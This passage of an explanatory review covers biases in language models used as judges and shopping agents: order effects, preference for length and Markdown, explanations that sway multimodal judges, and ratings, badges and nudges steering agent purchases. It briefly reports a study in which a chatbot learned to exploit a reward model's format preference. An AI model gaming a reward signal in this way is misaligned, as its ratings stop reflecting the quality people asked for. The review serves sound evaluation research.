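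Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026), in *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found an order bias of similar size in judgments of word definitions. They collected definitions from five English dictionaries and four language models, and had the same four models judge them in 8,000 blind comparisons. The judges preferred the definition shown first 65.7% of the time.

People show much less order bias when they compare texts. No More Marking's *superintelligent judges* reports that in about 37 million human decisions between two scripts, the left one won 51% of the time, whereas the language model the organisation tried as a judge favoured the second script. The 51% is an aggregate, though, so individual people could lean in opposite directions that cancel out.

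### Why the figures differ

Part of the conflict comes from comparing different measures. If every pair appeared in both orders and the judges had to pick a winner, a first-pick rate of 65.7% would mean a flip rate of at least 31%. Mazur's two figures are also compatible. A single model with a flip rate of 45% and a first-pick rate of 63% would choose whichever story was shown first in both orders for 35.5% of pairs, and whichever was shown second in both orders for 9.5%.

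But this can't explain the difference between GPT-5.4's 11.4% and 66%, since both are flip rates. Noise can't explain it either, because noise alone would flip at most about half of the pairs. Noise is also negligible for some judges. *Will the Judge Flip?* repeated 100 comparisons in the same order with four small judges, and no verdict changed. Swapping the answers in those pairs changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge.

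The most likely explanation is that two edits of one story are much closer in quality than two models' answers to a question. In the equations from the previous section, a judge has a preference $d$ for one answer on content and a lean $b$ toward one slot. If we ignore noise, swapping the answers flips its verdict exactly when $|d|<|b|$. Suppose a judge has a lean of 0.5 and its content preferences over many pairs follow a bell curve centred on zero. The judge flips on 8% of pairs if the standard deviation of those preferences is 5, and on 68% if it is 0.5. These numbers are invented, but they show that a judge with a fixed lean could produce results as far apart as those for GPT-5.4.

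In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (2025), Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino tested the role of uncertainty. They gave five models 7,609 questions in Italian, each with two possible answers. In the easiest version, the model also received a passage containing the right answer. The next version left out the passage. The hardest version replaced both answers with irrelevant ones and arbitrarily treated one as correct. The table shows how many percentage points a model's accuracy gained when the "correct" answer came first instead of second, so a negative number means the model favored the second position.

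| Model | With passage | Without passage | Both answers irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 37.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.1 | 3.3 | −17.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 2.1 | 15.3 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 2 | 1.7 | −6.9 | −26.6 |
| Phi-4-14B | 1.1 | −12.4 | 41.7 |

In all five models, the effect of order grew each time the evidence got weaker, whichever position the model favored. This is the best evidence that uncertainty increases position bias, though the experiment has some limitations. When the researchers removed the passage, they also told the models to pick the more plausible answer if neither seemed right. In the harder versions, up to about a quarter of some models' replies were unusable. The paper also describes the growth as exponential, but three levels of difficulty are too few to establish that.

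Subjectivity is another possible explanation, since nobody can prove that one version of a story is better. Tests on subjective material do show large order effects. Labruna and colleagues gave the same five models pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and asked which reply was more persuasive. All five were much more accurate when the reply that had persuaded someone came second. Phi-4's accuracy, for example, was 82% in that order and 18% in the other.

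The order of the answers can sway a judge even when one answer is objectively better, if the judge can't tell which. Every pair in JudgeBench has an objectively better answer, yet 13 of the 17 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on both benchmarks flipped their verdicts more often on JudgeBench than on the open-ended questions of MT-Bench. The four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* followed the same pattern, with flip rates of 32–50% on JudgeBench and 17–38% on MT-Bench. Among the exceptions in the tests by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with JudgeBench's labels on about 96% of pairs and flipped on only about 2%. Qwen 3 8B agreed on 64.5% and flipped on 36.7%. Some link between agreement and flipping is unavoidable, because a judge that flips is wrong in one of the two orders. The effect of order therefore depends on how close the answers seem to the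 judge, and they can seem close to a weak judge even when one is plainly wrong.

*Will the Judge Flip?* also roughly tests whether close calls explain the flips within single judges. It measures the margin between a judge's scores for the verdicts "A" and "B" just before the judge answers. For Qwen3-8B, a simple predictor based on this margin ranked a pair that flipped as riskier than one that did not 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For Llama-3.1-8B the figure was 52%, barely better than guessing. Close calls therefore account for some of the flips in Qwen3-8B and almost none in Llama-3.1-8B. Predictors based on the judges' internal activations did better, at 85% for Qwen3-8B and 62% for Llama-3.1-8B.

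Allowing ties is the hardest explanation to assess. It should lower the flip rate if judges call ties on close pairs, and Soumik's judges evidently did so when the answers were identical. Shi and colleagues forced a choice on MT-Bench but allowed ties on DevBench, so their results can't separate the effect of the rule from that of the benchmark. Claude 3 Haiku had its 77% flip rate on DevBench, where it could have called a tie. A proper test would run one judge on the same close pairs under both rules.

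### Proposed causes

The most concrete proposal concerns the model's architecture. In nearly all current language models, attention (the step that relates words to one another) lets each word draw only on the words before it. The model can therefore use the first answer when processing the second, but not the reverse. It also encodes each word's position. If the model could use each answer equally when processing the other, and had no information about their order, swapping them could not change the verdict. Models modified along these lines have performed better as judges.

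One-way attention makes position bias possible, but it doesn't explain why a particular judge prefers a particular slot. Models that share this architecture lean in different directions, and a single model can lean either way. On summaries of news articles, Zhang and colleagues found that order affected 329 of GPT-4o-mini's samples, with the model favouring the second summary in 273 and the first in 27. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the same model favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. The sample is small, but a model with no preference would show a lean at least that strong only about 2% of the time.

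Judges can favour a position even when they grade only one answer. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied judges that choose a score from a list of described options, and found that some favour the first option and others the last.

The letters may matter as well as the order. In most of these tests the first answer is always "A" and the second always "B", so a preference for the letter A can't be distinguished from a preference for the first slot. Labruna and colleagues discuss earlier work on multiple-choice questions that attributed the bias to the letters, and they argue that position also matters once a model is uncertain. But their own prompts on the Italian questions always labelled the first answer A and the second B, so their results can't separate the two effects. Separating them would require swapping the letters and the answers independently.

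Training data could explain why the slot a model favours depends on the task. Labruna and colleagues suggest that in online debates a stronger argument often comes later, as a reply to a weaker one, and that models may have learned this pattern. That would fit the Reddit replies, where all five models favoured the second slot, but the researchers did not test the explanation. One could test it directly by training two copies of a model on the same debates, with the order of the arguments reversed for one copy, and comparing how strongly each copy favours the second slot.

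Soumik attributes the small biases he measured to better instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. But he didn't test older judges on the same pairs, so he has no earlier figure for comparison. The bias also rose from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, which is hard to reconcile with steady improvement.

### Does order replace the criterion?

For the strongest judges in these tests, order changes the verdict mostly when the two answers are close. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict in both orders on at least 96% of the pairs in each benchmark, which a judge that chose by position could not do. GPT-5.4 kept its verdict on about 89% of pairs in each benchmark, and reversals were common only when the texts were nearly the same.

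Weaker judges sometimes come close to choosing by position alone. Claude 3 Haiku did on DevBench, and its successor, Claude Haiku 4.5, still has a strong position bias on some material. On the news summaries, Zhang and colleagues found 908 samples in which order affected Haiku 4.5's verdict. It favored the second summary in 794 of them and the first in one. They estimate its bias at −2.35 in log-odds, which means it would pick the second of two equally good summaries about 91% of the time, excluding ties. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a bias of only −0.11 on the same material. Yet Haiku 4.5's position bias looks unremarkable in Norman and colleagues' MT-Bench figures, so a judge with low bias on one benchmark can still have high bias on another.

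Even a bias that affects only close calls can distort an evaluation, because developers often use judges to compare models of similar quality. A preference for one position mostly adds noise if the order is randomised, but if one model's answer always comes first, the preference helps or hurts that model in every close pair. Ayyagari always put the reference answer first. He acknowledges that a position preference could therefore have shifted his win rates, and suggests checking this by swapping the order in a handful of the near-tied pairs.

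## Do judges favour longer and more heavily formatted answers?

Some judges prefer a longer answer even when the extra text adds nothing of value, a preference researchers call verbosity bias. Others are close to neutral. Judges can also show formatting bias, a preference for headings, lists or bold type when the content is the same. In most of the judges tested for both, formatting bias is stronger than verbosity bias.

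Early judges differed sharply in how often they preferred padded answers. In a 2023 test by Zheng and colleagues on 23 answers, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time. Wu and Aji reported in *Style Over Substance* (2023) that both human and machine evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

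Such a preference distorts rankings, because a developer can make a chatbot wordier much more easily than more accurate. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a chatbot's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, was exposed to this problem. Dubois and colleagues (2024) addressed it in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* with a regression. In simplified notation, for model $m$ and question $x$,

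$$\log\frac{P(\text{win})}{P(\text{loss})}=\theta_m+\phi_m\,g(\Delta\text{length})+\psi_m\gamma_x$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's general strength against the baseline, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the question, and $g$ is a function that flattens out as the length difference grows, so a huge difference counts for little more than a large one. After fitting the coefficients to the judge's verdicts, the researchers set the length difference to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

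For example, leaving difficulty aside, if $\theta_m$ is 0.1 and length adds 0.3, the raw log-odds are 0.4, which is a win rate of 60%. Without the length term, the log-odds are 0.1 and the win rate is 52%.

The correction is valid only to the extent that $\phi_m$ measures the effect of length itself. If a model writes more on the questions it knows most about, $\phi_m$ also includes some of the effect of that knowledge, and the correction removes wins that were due to better content. An experimenter has to edit the answers to separate the effect of length from that of content.

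### Editing the answers

Soumik ran the most direct experiment of this kind, testing five judges between April and June 2025. He had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions, and then write a longer version of each answer that was meant to elaborate without adding facts. The short versions averaged 64 words and the long ones 178. For 25 further pairs, he cut thorough answers of about 485 words to roughly 40% of their length, so that the longer version was more complete. He also paired plain-prose and Markdown versions of the same answer, Markdown being the notation that chatbots use for headings, lists and bold type.

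The judges could declare a tie. In the table, a score for padding or Markdown is the share of verdicts for the answer with that feature minus the share against it. A score of +1 means the judge always chose that answer, and 0 means no overall preference.

| Judge | Longer version of a padded pair | Complete answer chosen over cut one | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
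| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

A judge can favour formatting without favouring length. Claude Sonnet 4 did not favour padded answers, but it chose Markdown about as consistently as the Gemini models did. Soumik concludes that formatting bias exceeds verbosity bias in every model, but Llama is an exception in his own figures.

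The length results come from 50 pairs per model, so Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six verdicts and GPT-4o's −0.04 is a net difference of two. Neither is good evidence that the model prefers shorter answers. Llama's +0.44 is a net difference of 22 verdicts, which is hard to explain by chance.

Position could also have contributed. The longer text came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, and Soumik did not run these pairs in the opposite order. A judge that always picked the first answer would score (34 − 16)/50, or +0.36. None of the five judges is that extreme, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had an aggregate position bias of 0.125 in the tests by Norman and colleagues. If it favoured the first answer to the same degree here, position would account for about 0.09 of its score of +0.24.

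In the other 16 pairs, the "expansion" apparently came out shorter than the original, so choosing the longer text meant choosing the one without the padding, which is not verbosity bias.

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o chose the complete answers over the cut ones, which shows that they have no general aversion to long answers. However, a judge that always favoured longer texts would have made the same choices, and so would a judge that always chose the first slot, because the complete answer was always there.

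The paper also contradicts itself on one of its four main claims. It says that judges prefer concise answers, with negative scores on the padded pairs "across all models", but its table shows negative scores for only two of the five. The claim seems to be left over from an earlier analysis that treated the text shown first as the longer one, a mistake that Soumik corrected elsewhere in the paper. The corrected scores are the ones to use, though even their sign can depend on the instructions. Both negative scores became positive when the prompt asked for reasoning and scores on several criteria.

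The Markdown scores come from a better design. Soumik originally put the Markdown version first in every pair, but later added the reverse order and averaged the scores from both. A judge's preference for one position therefore can't explain a score such as +0.76.

### Does formatting help the reader?

A judge that prefers Markdown might be right to do so. Headings and lists can make an answer easier to follow, which matters if the judge is assessing helpfulness. The scores by topic give this objection some support. Each score is based on ten questions, with the answers shown in both orders.

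| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Facts | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |

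All five judges favoured Markdown least in creative writing, where bullet points rarely improve an answer. A uniform preference for Markdown would not produce that pattern. GPT-4o's average preference for Markdown was low because it favoured Markdown in factual answers but disfavoured it in stories.

To see whether people share the judges' preference, Soumik and one volunteer each looked at 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather read and use. One picked Markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, or 57% overall. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

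These percentages understate the gap between Llama and the two people, because the judges could declare a tie but the people had to choose. Llama chose plain prose in only 3% of the pairs, so about 24% were ties. Subtracting the share for prose from the share for Markdown gives +0.14 for the people, +0.13 for GPT-4o and +0.70 for Llama. But Llama scored only +0.40 over the full set, so the 30 pairs may not be typical.

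Two annotators, one of whom designed the experiment, can't establish what readers in general prefer. They agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about as often as two people choosing independently would. They also saw the headings and bullets displayed on screen, whereas a language model reads the symbols that produce them. Still, the comparison suggests that any benefit to readers is too small, or varies too much from reader to reader, to justify choosing Markdown nine times out of ten. A better test would measure, separately for each topic, whether people find facts faster or remember more when an answer has headings and lists.

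The objection is weaker if the judge is supposed to assess correctness, because putting a wrong calculation under a heading does not make it right.

The two versions differed only in formatting, so a score near +1 also does not show that formatting strongly influences the judge's choices when answers differ in other ways. Measuring its weight would require adding increasingly serious errors to the Markdown version until the judge chose the plain prose. Until someone runs that test, the safest reading is that formatting can decide comparisons between answers of nearly equal quality.

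### A correlation near zero

Norman and colleagues appear to contradict the results on padding. On MT-Bench, they measured a correlation between length and verdict of below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that developers who check their judges no longer need to prioritise verbosity bias under standard instructions for comparing two answers, but caution that they used only one set of instructions.

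All five of Soumik's judges are among the 21, but the two methods don't rank them in a similar order. Llama 3.3 70B, which most strongly preferred longer answers in his padded pairs, has a correlation of 0.0011. Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred shorter ones, has a correlation of 0.0035.

As an earlier section explained, a correlation across existing answers can miss a preference for length if the longer answers happen to be worse. But that explanation can't cover all 21 judges. Let $q$ be the difference in quality between two answers, $\ell$ the difference in length, and $\lambda$ the weight that a judge gives to length. If the judge goes by $q+\lambda\ell$, then the covariance between its leaning and length is

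$$\operatorname{Cov}(q,\ell)+\lambda\operatorname{Var}(\ell)$$

This is zero for exactly one value of $\lambda$. All the judges saw the same pairs, so if they assess quality in similar ways, the first term is about the same for each. Quality could then hide the length preference only of a judge with that value of $\lambda$. Llama and Claude should have had visibly different correlations, unless the weight they give to length is tiny compared with the differences in quality on MT-Bench.

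That last possibility is realistic because MT-Bench compares answers from models of very different ability, while Soumik's pairs differ in little but length. A judge with a weak preference for length could pick the padded text in most of Soumik's pairs and still choose by quality in almost all MT-Bench pairs.

Even so, the correlations are suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs and no true relationship, chance would typically produce correlations of about $1/\sqrt{2391}$, or 0.02, in either direction. The largest of the 21 correlations is only half that. The judges mostly agree with one another, so if one judge's correlation is small, the others' are likely to be small too, but the result is still surprising.

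The way the calculation combined the two orders might explain this result. Suppose X is 100 words longer than Y and a judge prefers X in both orders. If the calculation records both length and verdict by slot, the first order gives +100 words and a win for the first slot, and the second gives −100 words and a loss for the first slot. Both count as a preference for length. But if it records length by slot and the verdict by answer, X wins once at +100 and once at −100, and the two cancel. Every consistent judge would then have a correlation near zero, however strongly it favoured long answers. This is a conjecture, but the individual verdicts could settle it, and Norman and colleagues plan to release them.

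In either case, the correlation does not refute the experiments, because it describes only which answers won in one collection of pairs.

### Extra words or plausible detail?

Recent work on multimodal judges, which assess answers to questions about images, suggests that they reward what the words in an answer appear to contribute, rather than the number of words as the term "verbosity bias" implies.

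In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the explanation given with each answer while keeping the image, question and answer the same. They tested 14 judges, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions, 96 of them incorrectly, and each judge had to accept or reject every answer.

Most of the explanations were 80- to 100-word arguments for the answer, whether or not it was right. One control was generic text about the value of carefully examining "key visual elements", with no mention of anything in the image. Another was an explanation taken from a different question. The table gives averages over the 14 judges.

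| Text accompanying the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Generic text | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Explanation of another question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Adding generic text to answers made the judges slightly stricter, so extra words alone did not help. Adding a specific explanation made them accept more answers, both correct and wrong. Of the wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" when it saw them without added text, it accepted 36–39% with a plausible explanation, but only 10% with the generic text.

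The researchers use signal detection theory to determine whether the explanations helped the judges tell right from wrong. Let $R_w$ be the share of wrong answers rejected and $R_r$ the share of right answers rejected, and let $z$ convert a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. Then

$$d'=z(R_w)-z(R_r),\qquad c=\frac{z(R_w)+z(R_r)}{2}$$

Here $d'$ measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones, and $c$ measures its general readiness to reject. Gemma 3-27B, for instance, rejected 40.6% of wrong answers and 33.3% of right ones without explanations. With plain explanations, it rejected 30.2% and 17.9%. Its $c$ fell from −0.33 to −0.72, and its $d'$ rose from 0.19 to 0.40. It caught fewer errors but also wrongly rejected fewer right answers, so its overall accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed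 the drop in errors caught.

On average, plain explanations lowered $c$ by 0.39 and left $d'$ about the same. This makes the explanation a superficial cue by the definition in the first section. Every answer came with an explanation, so having one was no evidence that the answer was right, and the content of the explanations did not clearly improve the judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

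Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, flattery and appeals to experts, and found that on average they worked no better than a plain justification. The amount of rhetoric in a technique did not correlate with its effect. The judges seem to have responded to specific support for the answer rather than to forceful language.

This helps to reconcile the generic text with Soumik's padding. His longer answers elaborated on the question, so a judge could mistake the elaboration for substance. The generic text didn't address the question, so a judge could easily recognise it as empty, as human raters did when they scored it far below the real explanations for coherence. Attribute substitution would fit both results if judges substitute apparent detail for quality, with length only a rough proxy for that detail. But the two results come from different tasks. A proper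 test would give the same judge relevant and irrelevant padding of equal length.

The effect varied widely among judges. The eight open models rejected wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often when a plausible explanation was present. The rejection rate fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary models, but rose by 2 to 6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 6 to 11 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. Explanations did sway Luna on a separate set of questions, however. All the judges ran with their own reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so a judge that reasons at length might do better.

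Explanations seem to raise the ratings of wrong answers more when the answer and explanation form a single piece of text, as they usually do in ordinary use. With the two merged, explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.20–0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 when they were separate.

Lee, Park and Im (2026) report in *MM-JudgeBias* that length still affects multimodal judges directly. They gave five judges pairs of answers with the same meaning, one wordier than the other. The judges were more vulnerable to wordiness than to the order of the answers, and some strongly favoured the wordier version.

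Their main experiment shows how much an answer's score can depend on its appearance. They had judges score answers from 1 to 10, then score them again with the image replaced by a black rectangle and the question deleted. A judge then has nothing to check the answer against and should lower its score. Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell by 99% of the maximum possible drop, and those of Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning fell by 92%. GPT-5.1's fell by only 20%, even at high reasoning effort. For an answer first scored 9, that would be a drop to 7.4.

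Lee and colleagues let three judges decline to answer, because a judge forced to give a score might not know how to handle a missing question. GPT-5 mini declined in 17% of cases, but when it did give a score, it was no better at marking down answers whose image or question had been removed. For judges like these, much of the score depends on the answer's text alone, including its length, formatting and plausible detail.

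### Where the preference comes from

This preference most likely comes from how developers train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people choose longer or tidier answers more often, for good reasons or bad, the reward model can learn to reward length and tidiness for their own sake.

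Human voters also tend to favour longer and more heavily formatted answers. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors vote between answers from two unnamed chatbots. In August 2024, its operators added length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases to the regression that ranks the chatbots, an adjustment they call style control. Length had by far the largest coefficient, and some models, such as GPT-4o-mini, dropped in the ranking after this adjustment. As with length-controlled win rates, these coefficients may partly reflect real quality, since a longer answer often contains more information.

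*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) gives more direct evidence that training data can cause the preference. It reports that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favour patterns such as lists, links, bold text and emojis. The researchers then added answers with a biased format to a reward model's training data. Even when these answers made up less than 1% of the data, the model developed a strong preference for the format, and a chatbot trained against that model learned to exploit this preference.

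Reward models may also exaggerate patterns in their training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) looked at five features of answers: length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On average, these features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with those of a strong reward model (+0.36). A judge with such preferences would not just be copying human taste. This is consistent with the gap between Soumik's annotators and most of his judges.

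There is less evidence for the last step, from reward models to LLM judges. A chatbot trained to write in headings and lists may well come to treat them as signs of a good answer when judging. But GPT-4o was close to neutral between Markdown and plain prose, even though it was also trained on human preferences and often uses lists in its own answers. Learning to write in a style therefore doesn't always lead a model to prefer it as a judge, and the differences between developers' training methods are mostly not public.

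## What moves a shopping agent's choice?

In two large experiments from 2025, ratings, prices, endorsements and a product's position on the page all affected shopping agents' choices. It is less clear how agents combine these cues, and how much of their reliance on them is a mistake.

### Eight products on a page

Allouah and colleagues built a mock shop called ACES, in which the agent received a screenshot of eight products and had to buy one. The prompt described a user with no particular requirements and told the agent to judge what would suit a typical person. The table gives the weights they estimated from the agents' choices in August 2025. Row weights are relative to the bottom row, and column weights are relative to the fourth column.

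| Attribute | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| First column | −0.297 | 1.122 | −0.264 |
| Second column | 0.557 | 0.019 | −0.742 |
| Third column | 0.416 | −0.013 | 0.162 |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
| "Sponsored" badge | −0.135 | −0.248 | −0.263 |
| "Only X Remaining" badge | −0.076 | −0.105 | −0.342 |
| Price (logarithm) | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
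| Rating (per star) | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |
| Number of reviews (logarithm) | 0.415 | 0.739 | 0.501 |

All three agents favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns. If the eight products were identical and position had no effect, each would be picked 12.5% of the time. By these weights, Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the product in the second column of the top row 27% of the time and the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 would pick the one in the top left corner 37% of the time. Position affects Gemini 2.5 Flash less, and it would pick the product in its most favoured position, the third column of the top row, 20% of the time.

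Dividing by the price weight turns these effects into money, as an earlier section did for the "Overall Pick" badge. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row is worth

$$\exp\left(\frac{1.224}{1.623}\right)\approx 2.13$$

so a seller who moved up from the bottom row could roughly double the price without losing any sales to this agent. The same calculation for other attributes gives these price increases:

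| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| 0.1 more stars | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

The larger figures are extrapolations, since only about 1% of the random price changes doubled a price or more.

The "Sponsored" badge slightly lowered a product's chance of being chosen, for example from 10% to 8–9%. Advertising could still pay, because sponsorship usually buys a better position. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score, while the badge subtracts only 0.135.

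The wording of a listing also matters. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the title of one product per category without inventing features. For a desk pad, the model moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" forward and added "Large". When GPT-4.1 was also the buyer, the pad's share of purchases rose by 21.8 percentage points, one of the biggest gains. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, and the average gain was between 2.7 and 5.6 points, depending on the buying agent.

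### Small advantages

ACES also included tests with a right answer. The page showed eight copies of one product, identical except that one had a slightly higher rating or a slightly lower price. An agent choosing at random would miss the better copy 87.5% of the time.

When one copy was rated 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o failed to choose it in 71.7% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4 in 28.7%, GPT-4.1 in 15.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in none. Newer models did not always do better, as the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed in only 6.7%. Most of these agents did better when one copy had a 1% discount. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the discounted copy in 9.3% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 0.5%, though Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse than before, at 1.0%.

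Those last figures don't fit the weights in the first table. By Claude Sonnet 4's price weight, a 1% discount on one of eight identical products should raise its share of choices from 12.5% to 12.7%, but the agent chose it 99.5% of the time. This is probably because the randomness in the fitted formula stands in for everything the formula leaves out, such as how a title reads next to a particular price. Identical products differ very little in these ways, so a tiny price difference can decide the choice. The weights therefore describe pages like the ones used to estimate them and can badly understate an agent's sensitivity on other pages.

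### A text list, an update and newer models

An agent might misread a screenshot, so Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same data as a plain text list. Position still affected the agents' choices. Among identical products, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the first in the list about 30% of the time and the last about 4%. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first position, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third.

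The "Overall Pick" badge had more influence in the list than on the page. In the list, it would raise a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 58% for Claude Sonnet 4, 56% for GPT-4.1 and 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The exchange rates, which don't depend on how erratic an agent is, were also higher. For Claude Sonnet 4, the badge offset a price increase of 168% in the list, compared with 92% on the page. For GPT-4.1, it offset 178% in the list and 65% on the page. The format may be one reason. In an example list on a later poster by Allouah and colleagues, every product has a separate "overall_pick" field marked true or false, which makes the badge hard to overlook.

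Position preferences can also change when a developer updates a model. While the researchers were writing their paper, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with the official Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Preview version slightly preferred the bottom row (a weight of −0.071 for the top row), and its successor clearly preferred the top row (0.586). After the switch, one Fitbit watch's share of purchases fell by 25 percentage points, although nothing about the watch had changed. Even without a new version, Gemini's top-row weight rose from 0.344 in August to 0.659 in late September. The weights for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 barely changed over the same weeks.

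The poster extends the work to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It reports effects in the same directions, and position preferences still differ between models. It gives no coefficients, so it doesn't show whether the effects have shrunk.

### Two products at a time

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested many more models on a simpler choice. Their software, ABxLab, sits between the agent and an online shop and edits each page before the agent reads it. The agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to add the better product to the cart. It could click, scroll and switch tabs, and it took notes.

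The researchers ran over 80,000 trials with 17 models. In two thirds of the main trials, one product carried a nudge, a short sentence under its title such as "This product is a best seller!" They used ten nudges and three sets of trials, each with 50 pairs of products:

- In the original set, the ratings in a pair differed by up to 10 points out of 100 and the prices by up to 50%.
- A second set used new pairs with equal ratings.
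- The third set used those same pairs again, with equal prices as well.

Thirty people recruited online also made 50 choices each, from the original set only. The table shows how many percentage points more often each chooser picked the product with the given advantage than the product without it. For example, a difference of 61.8 points means the chooser picked the higher-rated product about 81% of the time and the other about 19%.

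| Chooser | Higher rated, original | Cheaper, original | Cheaper, equal ratings | Nudged, original | Nudged, equal ratings | Nudged, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 55.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
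| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | – | 9.9 | – | – |

GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always bought the product it had viewed first, regardless of these factors. Most of the other models tended to choose the second product when the ratings were equal. When the prices were equal too, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the second product by 47 points.

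Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more biased than people on every measure. The gap is large for ratings, but for nudges it depends on the model. Nine of the 17 models had a smaller nudge effect than people did in the original set, which is the only set that people also saw. The striking nudge effects come from pairs with equal ratings and prices, which were not tested on people.

The human average can also hide strong individual preferences. If one person takes a higher price as a sign of quality and another always buys the cheaper product, their choices partly cancel out. Each model's row comes from a single chooser tested repeatedly, so it is less affected by such differences. A fair comparison would require enough choices from each person to estimate that person's own weights.

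Some of the nudges, such as "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", are also real offers. On average across models, that offer was the second most effective nudge, after a claim that the product was the "top pick" of Wirecutter, a product review site. A free second item is a good reason to prefer one of two otherwise similar products, at least for consumables such as chocolate, but the offer worked almost as well on goods that people rarely need two of, such as mirrors and video projectors. In the original set, its effect was 37 points on durable goods and 42 on consumables.

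### Do agents work through a ranked list of cues?

Cherep and colleagues suggest that agents follow a hierarchy: they buy the higher-rated product, choose the cheaper one if the ratings are equal, and follow a nudge only if the prices are equal too. This seems to fit GPT-5 well. Its preference for the cheaper product rose from 24.5 to 75.5 points when the ratings were equal, and the effect of a nudge reached 53.3 points when the prices were equal too.

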